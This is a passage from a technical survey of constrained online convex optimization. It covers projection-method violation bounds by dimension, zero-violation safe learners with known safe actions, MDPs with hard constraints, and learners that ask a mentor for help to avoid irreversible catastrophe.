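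Because $x_t$ satisfies every rule up to round $t-1$, it can break only the newest one, and by at most $G$ times its distance from $S_t$. Bounding the violation is therefore a geometric problem, to find how large the sum of these distances can be when the sets can only shrink.

The method needs exact feedback, and the learner has to remember every rule and project onto the intersection of all of them, which can be slow. A single unusually strict rule restricts the learner for the rest of the run. If no action satisfies every rule, $S_t$ eventually becomes empty and the learner has no action to choose.

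### One dimension, boxes and balls

With one coordinate, $S_t$ is an interval. If a new rule leaves the learner outside the permitted interval, it has cut off at least the stretch between the learner and the new endpoint. The learner's distance from $S_t$ is therefore at most the length that the rule removed. The original interval has length $D$, and no rule can remove the same stretch twice, so

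$$\text{Hard violation} \le GD.$$

The agent that chooses a spending level between 0 and 1 overspends by at most 1 in total, over any number of rounds. If the limit alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, the agent permanently stops overspending once it sees the limit of 0.2.

In higher dimensions, total violation also stays bounded for any length of run if the permitted sets have convenient shapes. Vaze and Sinha show that it is at most $d^{3/2}GD$ when every $S_t$ is a ball, or when every $S_t$ is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The permitted sets are boxes when each rule sets separate limits on several quantities. With three quantities, the total violation is at most about $5.2\,GD$.

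For other shapes, they give a bound $\mathcal{V}$ that depends on the shapes of the sets and the distances between them. Their proof doesn't give a universal limit on $\mathcal{V}$, so they combine the projection method with the penalty method, switching to the penalty method if the violation grows too large. The combined algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and violation of order $\mathcal{V}$ or $\sqrt{T}\log T$, whichever is smaller.

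### The March 2026 result for two dimensions

According to Balasundaram and colleagues, researchers widely believed that with two or more coordinates, any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ must have a violation of at least order $\sqrt{T}$ on some sequence. Their March 2026 paper shows that this is false for $d = 2$. The algorithm is the projection method of Vaze and Sinha, unchanged, and only the analysis is new. With two coordinates,

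$$\text{Hard violation} \le 4\,GD\,T^{1/3}.$$

The table compares this with the penalty method's bound, taking $G = D = 1$.

| Rounds $T$ | Projection method, two coordinates | Penalty method, any number of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 1,049 |
| 10,000 | 86 | 4,240 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 60,800 |

Over a million rounds, the average violation is at most 0.0004 per round. The bound becomes useful after only eight rounds, when it drops below the largest possible violation.

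The one-dimensional proof fails in the plane because a rule can cut off a corner of the permitted set without shrinking the set much. Gradient steps may then carry the learner to another corner, where this can happen again. The new proof therefore tracks both the perimeter and the area of the permitted set.

Suppose a new rule leaves the learner at distance $p$ from $S_t$. Draw the line through the nearest point of $S_t$, perpendicular to the direction the learner has to move. All of $S_t$ lies on the far side of this line. Let $w$ be the length of the part of the line inside the old set $S_{t-1}$. The learner's position and the two ends of this segment form a triangle that lies inside $S_{t-1}$ and entirely outside $S_t$.

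The area of the triangle is $pw/2$, so the permitted set loses at least this much area. The perimeter also falls, because the boundary no longer has to go around the learner's old position. It falls by at least

$$\sqrt{p^2 + \frac{w^2}{4}} - \frac{w}{2}.$$

For a violation distance of $p = 0.01$, the two losses depend on $w$ as follows.

| Width $w$ of the cut | Minimum loss of area | Minimum loss of perimeter |
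|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0062 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 |

A narrow cut removes little area but shortens the perimeter a lot, and a wide cut does the reverse. The least costly cut for the adversary lies in between, with $w$ of order $\sqrt{p}$ when $D = 1$. Whatever the width, adding the two losses with a suitable weight gives

$$\text{perimeter lost} + \frac{2}{D}\,(\text{area lost}) \;\ge\; \frac{p^{3/2}}{\sqrt{2D}}.$$

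A set whose points are at most $D$ apart has a perimeter of at most $\pi D$ and an area of at most $\pi D^2/4$. The left side therefore adds up to at most $1.5\pi D$ over the whole run, and the $p^{3/2}$ terms add up to at most about $6.7\,D^{3/2}$. With $D = 1$, the learner can be 0.01 away from the permitted set at most about 6,700 times, even in an endless run.

The exponent $1/3$ comes from spreading this allowance evenly over the rounds. For a given sum of $p^{3/2}$, the sum of the distances is largest when they are all equal. Each distance is then about $(6.7/T)^{2/3}$, so the $T$ distances add up to about $3.5\,T^{1/3}$, which Balasundaram and colleagues round up to $4\,T^{1/3}$.

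This last step treats each round separately, so it allows the adversary to make the most efficient cut every time, even though earlier cuts may have left the set with the wrong shape for it. Balasundaram and colleagues therefore conjectured that the projection method's violation is bounded by a constant when $d = 2$. They thought a proof would have to account for each violation over several rounds.

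Surface area and volume are the natural substitutes for perimeter and area when there are three or more coordinates, but Balasundaram and colleagues found that they give bounds worse than $\sqrt{T}$. In the plane, the set's perimeter is proportional to its average width, and they found no measure with a similar relationship in higher dimensions.

### Order $\sqrt{T}$ in every dimension

*Improved Guarantees for Constrained Online Convex Optimization via Self-Contraction* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) covers the remaining dimensions with a different geometric idea. According to *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026), it proves that the projection method has regret and hard violation of order $\sqrt{T}$ for any $d$. This improves on the penalty method's bound by removing the logarithm.

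A path is self-contracted if, on the way to any of its later points, it never gets further from that point. *Ubiquitous algorithms in convex optimization generate self-contracted sequences* (2020) notes that any bounded self-contracted path in a finite-dimensional space has finite length.

Repeated projection onto shrinking convex sets produces such a path. Every later point lies inside the current set, so each projection brings the learner closer to all of them. Without losses, the projection method's total movement is therefore bounded for a fixed $d$, and so is its violation, as Vaze and Sinha had already proved. Gradient steps break this property, since a loss can push the learner away from where it will end up. These steps have a total length of at most about $2D\sqrt{T}$, the same order as Sarkar and Sinha's violation bound.

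Balasundaram and colleagues describe that bound as independent of $d$. The exponent can be independent of $d$, but the constant in front of $\sqrt{T}$ has to grow with $d$, as an example with $d = T$ and $G = D = 1$ shows. The rule in round $t$ requires coordinate $t$ to be at least 0, so the action with all coordinates at 0 satisfies every rule. The learner starts with coordinate 1 at $-\tfrac12 T^{-1/4}$, and each later coordinate starts at $e^{-1/\sqrt{T}}$ times the one before it.

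In each round, the learner breaks the new rule by $\tfrac12 T^{-1/4}$, and the projection then lifts that coordinate to 0. The loss also pushes the learner directly away from the origin, which multiplies all the remaining coordinates by $e^{1/\sqrt{T}}$. This step is shorter than $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the method's step size permits it. It brings the next coordinate to exactly $-\tfrac12 T^{-1/4}$ just before its rule appears.

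The total violation is $\tfrac12 T^{3/4}$, or 500 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for $\sqrt{T}$. For a fixed $d$ this sequence ends after $d$ rounds, so it does not contradict a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ for long runs. But if the bound is to hold for every $T$, its constant must be at least $\tfrac12 d^{1/4}$. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate alone is therefore a weak guarantee for an action with very many coordinates, such as the weights of a neural network.

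### The July 2026 lower bound for the projection method

The conjecture of bounded violation in the plane lasted about four months. In July, the three researchers who had made it proved that for $d \ge 2$ the projection method's hard violation can reach order

$$T^{\frac{d-1}{2d}}.$$

For $d = 2$ this is $T^{1/4}$, which grows without limit.

In the proof, an adversary leads the learner around a series of shrinking spheres. In a two-dimensional example with 10,000 rounds, the spheres are circles and the available actions form a disc of radius 1. The adversary uses 100 circles that share the disc's center, with radii that fall in equal steps from 1 to just over 1/2, and marks ten points on each circle. The run has one ten-round phase for each of the 1,000 marked points.

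1. At the start of a phase, the learner is at a marked point. A new rule forbids everything beyond a straight line that just touches the next smaller circle. This cuts off the learner's point, and the learner breaks the rule by $0.005\,G$.
2. The learner projects onto the line and lands on the smaller circle.
3. The rule stays the same for the other nine rounds. The losses push the learner in a straight line to the next marked point on the larger circle, which no rule has forbidden yet.
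4. After the tenth point, the learner is already at the first marked point of the smaller circle, and the process continues from there.

The marked points must be far enough apart that cutting off one leaves the others permitted, but close enough together for nine gradient steps to cover the distance. Both conditions hold here, and the total violation is $1{,}000 \times 0.005\,G = 5G$. A run of $T$ rounds has about $T^{3/4}$ phases with a violation of about $\tfrac12 G/\sqrt{T}$ each, so the total violation is of order $T^{1/4}$.

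The losses are needed to push the learner back out. Without them, it would stay on the smaller circle after its first projection, and the remaining cuts around the larger circle would miss it.

In $d$ dimensions the construction uses $T^{1/d}$ spheres, each with on the order of $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$ points. The table shows the resulting range for the projection method. The last column leaves out constants.

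| Coordinates $d$ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Range at $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{1/3}$ | 32 to 100 |
| 3 | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 10 | $T^{9/20}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 501 to 1,000 |

The number of points that the lower bound's proof guarantees on each sphere contains the factor $\pi^{d-1}/2^{d^2}$, which is about 0.02 for $d = 3$ and about $2 \times 10^{-26}$ for $d = 10$. With ten coordinates, the bound is therefore too small to be informative for any run of realistic length. It still shows how the worst case grows with $T$, and the true constants may be much larger.

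### What remains possible for other algorithms

The July result concerns only the projection method. The adversary can work out that method's path in advance and place each cut exactly where the learner will be, but a different learner may not be at those points.

The two-dimensional sequence cannot prove a lower bound for all algorithms, because a small change to the learner avoids every violation. Suppose the learner computes the same path but plays each action a fraction $1/\sqrt{T}$ closer to the center of the disc. At the start of each phase, it is already on the permitted side of the new line. The shift adds at most $G/\sqrt{T}$ to the loss per round, so regret remains of order $\sqrt{T}$. The modified algorithm is not better in general, because the adversary could make deeper cuts against it, and a learner does not normally know a point that all future rules will permit.

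Sinha and Vaze's 2025 method can already reduce violation in the plane to order $T^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, but only with regret of order $T^{3/4}$.

For every fixed dimension $d \ge 2$, it is an open question whether an algorithm can keep regret at order $\sqrt{T}$ while its hard violation stays bounded as $T$ grows. In two dimensions, the best known upper bound on violation with this regret is $4\,GD\,T^{1/3}$, and no one has proved that violation must grow with $T$.

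## What it takes never to break the rule

Penalty and projection methods let the learner break rules but limit the total violation. Other methods allow no violation in any round. A learner that knows nothing about the rule may break it with its first action, so these methods assume that it knows a safe action from the start. They also require the rule to be fixed, come from a fixed distribution or change slowly, because an adversary could otherwise forbid each action just as the learner tried it.

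### Moving outwards from a safe action

The method is easiest to follow when feedback is exact but local. Hutchinson and Alizadeh, in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback*, study a fixed unknown rule $g(x) \le 0$. After acting, the learner sees the value and slope of $g$ at its own action and nothing about the rule elsewhere. It also knows that the curvature of $g$ lies between two positive numbers, $M$ and $L$. This gives a lower and an upper estimate of $g$ at every other action:

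$$g(x_t) + \nabla g(x_t)\cdot(x - x_t) + \tfrac{M}{2}\|x-x_t\|^2 \;\le\; g(x) \;\le\; g(x_t) + \nabla g(x_t)\cdot(x - x_t) + \tfrac{L}{2}\|x-x_t\|^2.$$

The pessimistic set contains every action whose upper estimate is at most zero, so the rule certainly permits all of them. The optimistic set contains every action whose lower estimate is at most zero, so it includes all permitted actions and perhaps some forbidden ones.

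1. The learner takes an action that it has already proved safe, and sees the slope of the loss and the value and slope of the rule.
2. It computes the pessimistic and optimistic sets.
3. It keeps a target, which may be a forbidden action. It updates the target with a gradient step on the latest loss and moves it to the nearest point of the optimistic set.
4. It moves from its current action towards the target, as far as the pessimistic set allows.

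Suppose the spending agent faces the constraint $x^2 - 1/4 \le 0$, so the limit is 1/2. The curvature is 2, but the agent knows only that it is between 1 and 4. The agent also knows that spending nothing is safe. The table shows what happens if it always moves to the highest level it can prove safe.

| Current spending | Highest level that is certainly safe | Highest level that might be safe |
|---|---|---|
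| 0 | 0.354 | 0.707 |
| 0.354 | 0.483 | 0.512 |
| 0.483 | 0.4997 | 0.5001 |

After three moves the agent is within 0.0003 of the limit and has never crossed it. The full method approaches the limit more slowly because its gradient steps shrink as the horizon grows.

The learner's regret is at most $\kappa DG\sqrt{T}$, where $\kappa = L/M$, $D$ again bounds the distance between actions, and $G$ again bounds the slope of the losses. The targets have low regret by the usual argument for gradient methods, since the optimistic set always contains the comparator. The learner can always cover at least a fraction $1/\kappa$ of the distance to the target, so it stays close to the target. In the spending example $\kappa$ is 4, so the bound is four times the bound for a gradient method that is given the rule in advance.

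A linear rule has no curvature, which makes $\kappa$ infinite and the bound useless. Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2025), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps*, remove the need for curvature. After each gradient step on the loss, their learner takes a corrective step towards satisfying a slightly stricter version of the rule, using the value and slope it saw at its last action. The extra strictness leaves a buffer of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the steps on the loss are small enough to stay inside it. Regret is again of order $\sqrt{T}$, provided the constraint is not too flat near its boundary.

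When the rule is fixed, a learner using this method satisfies it in every round if it starts inside the buffer. If it starts at an arbitrary action, it may break the rule for roughly the first $\log T$ rounds but never afterwards. With 20,000 rounds and the constants from Hutchinson and Alizadeh's simulation, the theorem rules out violations from round 30 onwards. In the simulation, the learner with a safe start never broke the rule, but it had higher regret than a penalty method that did.

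If the learner sees only values and no slopes, it can estimate the slopes by trying several nearby actions, but those actions must be safe too. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2024) shows that a learner taking $d+1$ actions per round can achieve regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ with no violations. This requires a starting action that satisfies the rule with some slack, and the rule must again be curved.

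### Learning the rule through noise

With noisy measurements, the learner can never be certain where the limit is, so the guarantee is only that, with high probability, all its actions are safe. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, minimize one fixed loss under unknown linear rules. They give the example of a doctor choosing among therapies whose effects on the patient are unknown, so experimenting freely could do harm.

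Their learner measures the rules at points close to its current action, fits linear rules to all its measurements so far, and finds which other rules are still plausible given the data. An action counts as safe only if every plausible rule permits it. At step $t$ the learner moves a fraction $1/(t+2)$ of the way towards the action that looks best under the fitted rules. The points it measures can lie just outside the limit unless it makes the rules slightly stricter.

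The number of measurements needed depends on the initial slack. If the first action has slack $s$, about $s/t$ may be left after $t$ steps. The error of an estimate from $N$ measurements is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ and must be smaller than the remaining slack, so $N$ must be of order $(t/s)^2$. Halving the initial slack therefore quadruples the number of measurements. In experiments, a variant that measured only until the next action passed the safety test needed far fewer measurements than the theory requires.

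Usmanova and colleagues do not prove a regret bound. In online learning, every measurement is also an action with a loss, so cautious exploration adds regret. Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, gave the first such bound, of order $T^{2/3}$. Their learner begins by experimenting close to a known safe action. If this takes $n$ rounds, it adds regret of order $n$ and leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the estimated rule. That error can add as much as $T/\sqrt{n}$ regret over the rest of the run. The two amounts are equal when $n$ is $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 rounds out of a million.

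*Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) avoids the separate experimental stage and reduces the regret to order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The learner chooses an action from an optimistic set, then scales it back towards the safe action until every plausible rule permits it. Scaling preserves the action's direction, so the learner gathers information about the directions it chose.

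A simplified spending problem shows how an agent can become less cautious as it learns. In each round, the agent buys a quantity $x$ between 0 and 1, and its bill must not exceed 1/2. The true price is 1, but the agent knows only that the price is at most 2, and it sees each bill with a random error of standard deviation 0.1. Buying nothing is safe but teaches it nothing, because the bill would be zero at any price. The agent therefore starts by buying 0.25, which is safe because the bill would be 1/2 even at a price of 2. After that, it buys as much as it could afford if the price were three standard errors above its estimate. The table assumes that the estimate equals the true price.

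| Purchases so far | Three standard errors | Next quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate yet | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.386 |
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.468 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.490 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.497 |

This agent loses about 20 units over 1,000 rounds and 61 over 10,000 compared with one that knew the price and always bought 0.5. The loss grows on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. A margin of three standard errors would not rule out every mistake in a long run, so the actual method uses a wider margin that grows slowly with $T$.

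Hutchinson and colleagues also cover rules drawn afresh in each round, but for these they guarantee only that the expected constraint value is at most zero. For example, if a coin flip sets the limit at 0.2 or 0.8, spending 0.5 meets this guarantee but breaks the limit half the time.

With noise, knowing a safe action is not enough if that action lies exactly on the limit. Aggarwal proves that a learner in this position that guarantees regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ must violate the budget by order at least $\sqrt{T\log T}$ on some problems, even when the rule is fixed and linear.

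### Rules that change slowly

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, let the rule change, but no action's constraint value may change by more than a known amount $\delta$ from one round to the next. Feedback is exact. In the simplest method, the learner takes the best action for the previous loss under a stricter version of the previous rule, $g_{t-1}(x) + \delta \le 0$. Safety follows in one line:

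$$g_t(x_t) \le g_{t-1}(x_t) + \delta \le 0.$$

The learner needs a known safe action only for the first round. Every rule must also permit some action with a fixed margin, though not necessarily the same action each time, because otherwise the stricter rule might permit nothing. For example, if the spending limit alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, $\delta$ is 0.6, and after a round with a limit of 0.2 the stricter rule would require negative spending.

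Hamoud and colleagues measure regret against the best permitted action of each round, so the comparator changes too. Let $V$ be $\delta T$ plus the total change in the losses over the run. Regret is of order $\sqrt{VT}$ for strongly convex losses and $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for other convex losses.

These bounds can be much larger than the actual loss. If the spending limit moves by at most 0.001 per round, the agent can spend 0.001 less than the last limit and never overspend. Over 10,000 rounds, it gives up about 10 units compared with always spending exactly the limit, while the general bound for convex losses is of order 1,000 here.

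Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If a coin flip moves the limit up or down by $\delta$ in each round, an agent that must never overspend can spend at most the last limit minus $\delta$, so it loses $\delta$ per round on average. With a fixed $\delta$, its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Hamoud and colleagues leave open the question of general lower bounds for slowly changing rules.

Solving a constrained problem in every round can take a lot of computation, so the paper also gives a faster method based on a penalty weight. Unlike the slow exponential penalty, this weight has to react before the next action. The learner lowers it in small steps while its actions satisfy the stricter rule. When an action would break that rule, the learner raises the weight in a single step large enough to restore safety. The regret is of the same order as before for strongly convex losses, but rises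 to order $V^{1/7}T^{6/7}$ for other convex losses.

Rules that only loosen are easier to handle, because a safe action stays safe. Hutchinson and Alizadeh's curvature-based method also works for such rules, provided the learner sees the value and slope of the next rule at its current action before it moves.

### The price of a small starting margin

How much performance a learner must give up to stay safe depends on how much slack the known safe action leaves. Zuo and Stradi determined this dependence for decision processes with adversarial losses and stochastic rules in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (October 2026). The learner sees losses and costs only along the path it takes in each episode. It starts with a safe policy whose margin $b$ it knows. The largest margin of any policy, $\rho$, is at least $b$ and is unknown to the learner.

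To explore, the learner chooses at random before each episode between the safe policy and a candidate. If the safe policy has margin $b$ and the candidate might break the rule by as much as $e$, the learner can run the candidate with probability $b/(b+e)$ and still satisfy the rule in expectation. For $e = 0.5$, this probability is 4% with a margin of 0.02 and 17% with a margin of 0.1. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm therefore first searches for a safe policy with a larger margin. It stops searching when it has proved that a policy's margin is at least half the algorithm's optimistic estimate of $\rho$, and uses that policy as the safe policy for the rest of the run.

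Ignoring logarithms and the size of the decision process, the regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{b\rho},$$

and no algorithm that satisfies the rule in every episode with high probability can improve on this order. The second term is 50 for $b = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, and 500 for $b = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The lower bound assumes that $\rho$ is at most 1/8, so it covers only the latter pair.

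The $1/(b\rho)$ term comes from a game with one decision per episode and three actions. The known safe action has a loss of 1 and a margin of $b$. The other two have no loss. On average, one is $\rho$ below the limit and the other is $2\rho$ above it, but the learner does not know which is which.

Until it finds out, the learner has to choose probabilities that are safe in both cases. If it gives the two uncertain actions a total probability of $p$, the constraint value averaged over the two cases is $p\rho/2 - (1-p)b$. This must not be positive, so

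$$p \le \frac{2b}{\rho + 2b}.$$

With $b = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.1$, $p$ is at most 2/7, so the learner takes the safe action, and incurs its loss of 1, in at least 71% of episodes. The costs it observes are random, so telling the two cases apart takes on the order of $1/\rho^2$ observations of the uncertain actions, or about 100. At 2/7 of an observation per episode, this takes about 350 episodes, and in general on the order of $1/(b\rho)$. If the learner raises $p$ above its limit sooner, it breaks the rule in one of the two cases, and it cannot yet tell from its observations which case it is in.

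Because its constants are small, the proof guarantees only about $1/(768\,b\rho)$ cautious episodes, which rounds up to one for these margins. The result therefore establishes how the number of cautious episodes grows as the margins shrink, but it does not give a realistic count.

The $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ term has a different cause. Suppose a zero-loss action either meets the limit exactly or exceeds it by $1/(8\sqrt{T})$. Even $T$ observations cannot reliably distinguish these cases, so a safe learner must keep assigning some probability to worse actions in every episode. With $\rho = 0.1$ and a million episodes, the proof shows that regret is at least 312 with probability close to 3/4.

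Earlier work left a gap between upper and lower bounds. According to Zuo and Stradi, Stradi and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ for the same problem, but their algorithm's regret bound was of order $\sqrt{T}/b^2$. Zuo and Stradi improve the analysis of that algorithm to $\sqrt{T}/b$, then present their own algorithm. Genalti and colleagues (2025) matched the order $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ in the simpler case of a single state, but their learner starts with the policy with the largest margin and knows its expected costs. The table compares the bounds for a million episodes with $b = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.1$, again without constants and logarithms.

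| Result | Known at the start | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stradi and colleagues (2025) | policy with margin $b$ | $\sqrt{T}/b^2$ | 2,500,000 |
| Same algorithm, new analysis | policy with margin $b$ | $\sqrt{T}/b$ | 50,000 |
| Zuo and Stradi | policy with margin $b$ | $\sqrt{T}/\rho + 1/(b\rho)$ | 10,500 |
| Genalti and colleagues (2025) | policy with margin $\rho$ | $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ | 10,000 |

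A poor safe policy therefore adds a one-time loss of about 500 here, however long the run. This loss matters if the initial margin is tiny. At $b = 0.0001$ it would be 100,000, ten times the other term. Stradi and colleagues also have an algorithm that doesn't need to be given a safe policy, but it breaks the rule while it looks for one, with a total violation of order $1/\rho^4$, or 10,000 for $\rho = 0.1$.

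In all these guarantees for decision processes, violation is calculated from the probabilities the learner gives its actions, not from the action it draws. In the three-action game, a learner that counts as safe in every episode may still take one of the two uncertain actions in up to 2/7 of episodes, and one of those two exceeds the limit by 0.2 on average. If every individual action had to be safe, the learner could never try either uncertain action.

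## When one violation cannot be undone

A small total violation may be acceptable when a rule limits spending, but not when breaking the rule can kill a patient. Suppose a learner's violations total 1,000 over a million rounds, and each unit of violation carries a 1% chance of irreparable harm. The average violation is only 0.001 per round, but the chance of avoiding such harm for the whole run is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

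Chances of survival multiply across rounds, so small risks in many rounds can make disaster almost certain. For survival to be likely, the risks of all rounds must add up to nearly zero, so the average risk per round has to fall faster than $1/T$, which sublinear violation does not guarantee.

### A mentor who answers before the act

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) take as their objective the chance of completing the whole run without a catastrophe. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. Let $\mu_t(s,x)$ be the probability that action $x$ in situation $s$ causes no catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before. The objective is the product of these probabilities over all rounds.

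In each round, the agent first sees the situation $s_t$, a list of $n$ numbers. It can then act on its own or ask a mentor, who follows a fixed policy $\pi$. If it asks, the mentor shows the action $\pi(s_t)$ and the agent takes it. The mentor's answers are the agent's only feedback. It never sees $\mu_t$, because in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

Regret in this problem is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, on the same sequence of situations:

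$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,\pi(s_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,x_t).$$

The agent's total expected regret, not just its average, should go to zero as $T$ grows, while the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than $T$. An agent could meet the first goal alone by always asking, or the second alone by never asking. Risk already taken does not go away as a run continues, but an agent that expects a longer run can be more careful from the start.

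Answers also have to carry over from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which requires a constant $L$ such that, for any two situations $s$ and $s'$,

$$|\mu_t(s,\pi(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi(s'))| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

If the agent in situation $s$ copies what the mentor did in $s'$, its chance of surviving that round therefore differs from the mentor's by at most $L$ times the distance between $s$ and $s'$.

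### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent's worst-case regret goes to 1 if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than $T$. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly does not survive, although the mentor certainly would. This remains true even if the situations are random and the agent knows $L$ and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

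In the proof, a situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The adversary divides the interval into $m$ equal sections and flips a coin for each section to decide which action is safe there. The safe action never causes a catastrophe, while the other action's risk rises steadily from zero at the section's edges to $L/(2m)$ at its midpoint. Because both actions are safe at every edge, the adversary can choose the safe action separately in each section without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about which action is safe in any other.

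With $L = 1$, a million rounds and 100 questions, the adversary can use 10,000 sections. A wrong action then carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the agent has no information about at least 9,900 of the sections, so it acts wrongly in about 495,000 rounds. The risks add up to about 12.4, and the agent survives with probability $e^{-12.4}$, or about 4 in a million. (The inequalities in the formal proof are looser and show only that survival is below about 46% for these numbers.)

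The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there are too few sections, the agent can ask about all of them. If there are as many sections as rounds, the risks are so small that even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with probability at least about $e^{-L/2}$, which is 61% for $L = 1$. If the number of questions is sublinear in the number of rounds, long enough runs leave room between the two numbers, and Plaut and colleagues use their geometric mean.

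The theorem does not cover agents that ask in a fixed share of rounds, but the same construction shows that the share must be large. Suppose an agent asks in 1% of rounds and the adversary uses twice as many sections as the agent has questions. The total risk is then about 3.1, so the agent has about a 4% chance of surviving, however long the run is.

### Acting in familiar situations and asking in others

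The construction needs a mentor whose behaviour becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can achieve both goals if it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. A finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. A finite VC dimension, which is a weaker limit on the class's flexibility, is also sufficient if the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated in any small region.

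The agent acts if its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks the mentor. Plaut and colleagues also give a simple version for situations described by a single number. Suppose the mentor takes one action below an unknown threshold and another above it. The agent divides the number line into short intervals, asks once in each interval it visits, and repeats that answer whenever it returns. After using an interval many times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in any half where it has no answer. It can be wrong only in an interval that contains the threshold, and those intervals keep getting shorter, so its mistakes become less risky.

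This version has explicit constants. With $L = 1$, situations between 0 and 1, and a million rounds, one choice of interval length gives at most about 158,000 questions (16% of rounds) and a chance of survival at most 0.004 below the mentor's. Over 100 million rounds, these bounds fall to 5% of rounds and 0.0004. The situations can be fully adversarial here, even though thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, which means no ordinary online learner can learn them from adversarial situations. Local generalization helps because it makes mistakes near the threshold almost harmless.

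For more complicated policies, the agent also needs a way to predict the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the following procedure.

1. An ordinary online learner predicts which action the mentor would take.
2. The agent finds the most similar situation in which it asked for help because of unfamiliarity and the mentor took that same action. If this situation is more than a distance $r$ away, the agent asks.
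3. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random in about $k$ of the $T$ rounds to train the online learner.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes. If the class is learnable, the learner needs only a few corrections, but it discovers only about one in every $T/k$ mistakes, so it makes on the order of $T/k$ mistakes in total. The distance test limits the risk of each mistake to $Lr$, so regret is at most of order $(T/k)\,Lr$. The test adds about $1/r^n$ questions, which is roughly the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover the space of situations.

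With one coordinate and a million rounds, the paper sets the number of random questions to about 31,600 and the distance to 0.001. Up to constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 mistakes with a risk of at most $0.001L$ each, so its regret is about $0.03L$. The distance test adds only about 1,000 questions.

Performance gets much worse as the number of coordinates grows. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and assumes a million rounds. The two algorithms balance risk against questions differently.

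| Coordinates of the situation | Regret, 2024 algorithm | Share of rounds with a question, 2024 | Regret, 2025 algorithm | Share of rounds with a question, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |

The omitted logarithm is about 14 at this horizon, so with ten coordinates both regret bounds are far above 1 and guarantee nothing. Under the same simplifications, an agent using the 2025 algorithm with ten coordinates would need $10^{44}$ rounds before it asked in only 1% of them. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could help a lot.

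The agent must be able to measure distances between situations perfectly, but it does not need to know $L$ or construct the coordinates. Plaut and colleagues use the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description based on size alone could violate the assumption, and a suitable one would have to place the spots far apart.

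Prohibitions often have sharp boundaries. Two patients' files may be almost identical except that only one contains a signed consent form. If the agent's similarity measure treats them as close, the agent will open the wrong file without asking. A suitable measure must already reflect which differences matter to the rule, and this is part of what the agent was supposed to learn.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, agents that ask sublinearly many questions fail even if the situations are random and the mentor's policy is very simple. In their example, the mentor takes one action inside a short interval and another action everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's policy is fatal. The agent is unlikely to ask a question inside that interval before it makes a mistake there.

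### Environments that do not reset

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper adds an ordinary reward and lets the agent's actions determine which situations come next. The agent is never reset and may be unable to return to an earlier state.

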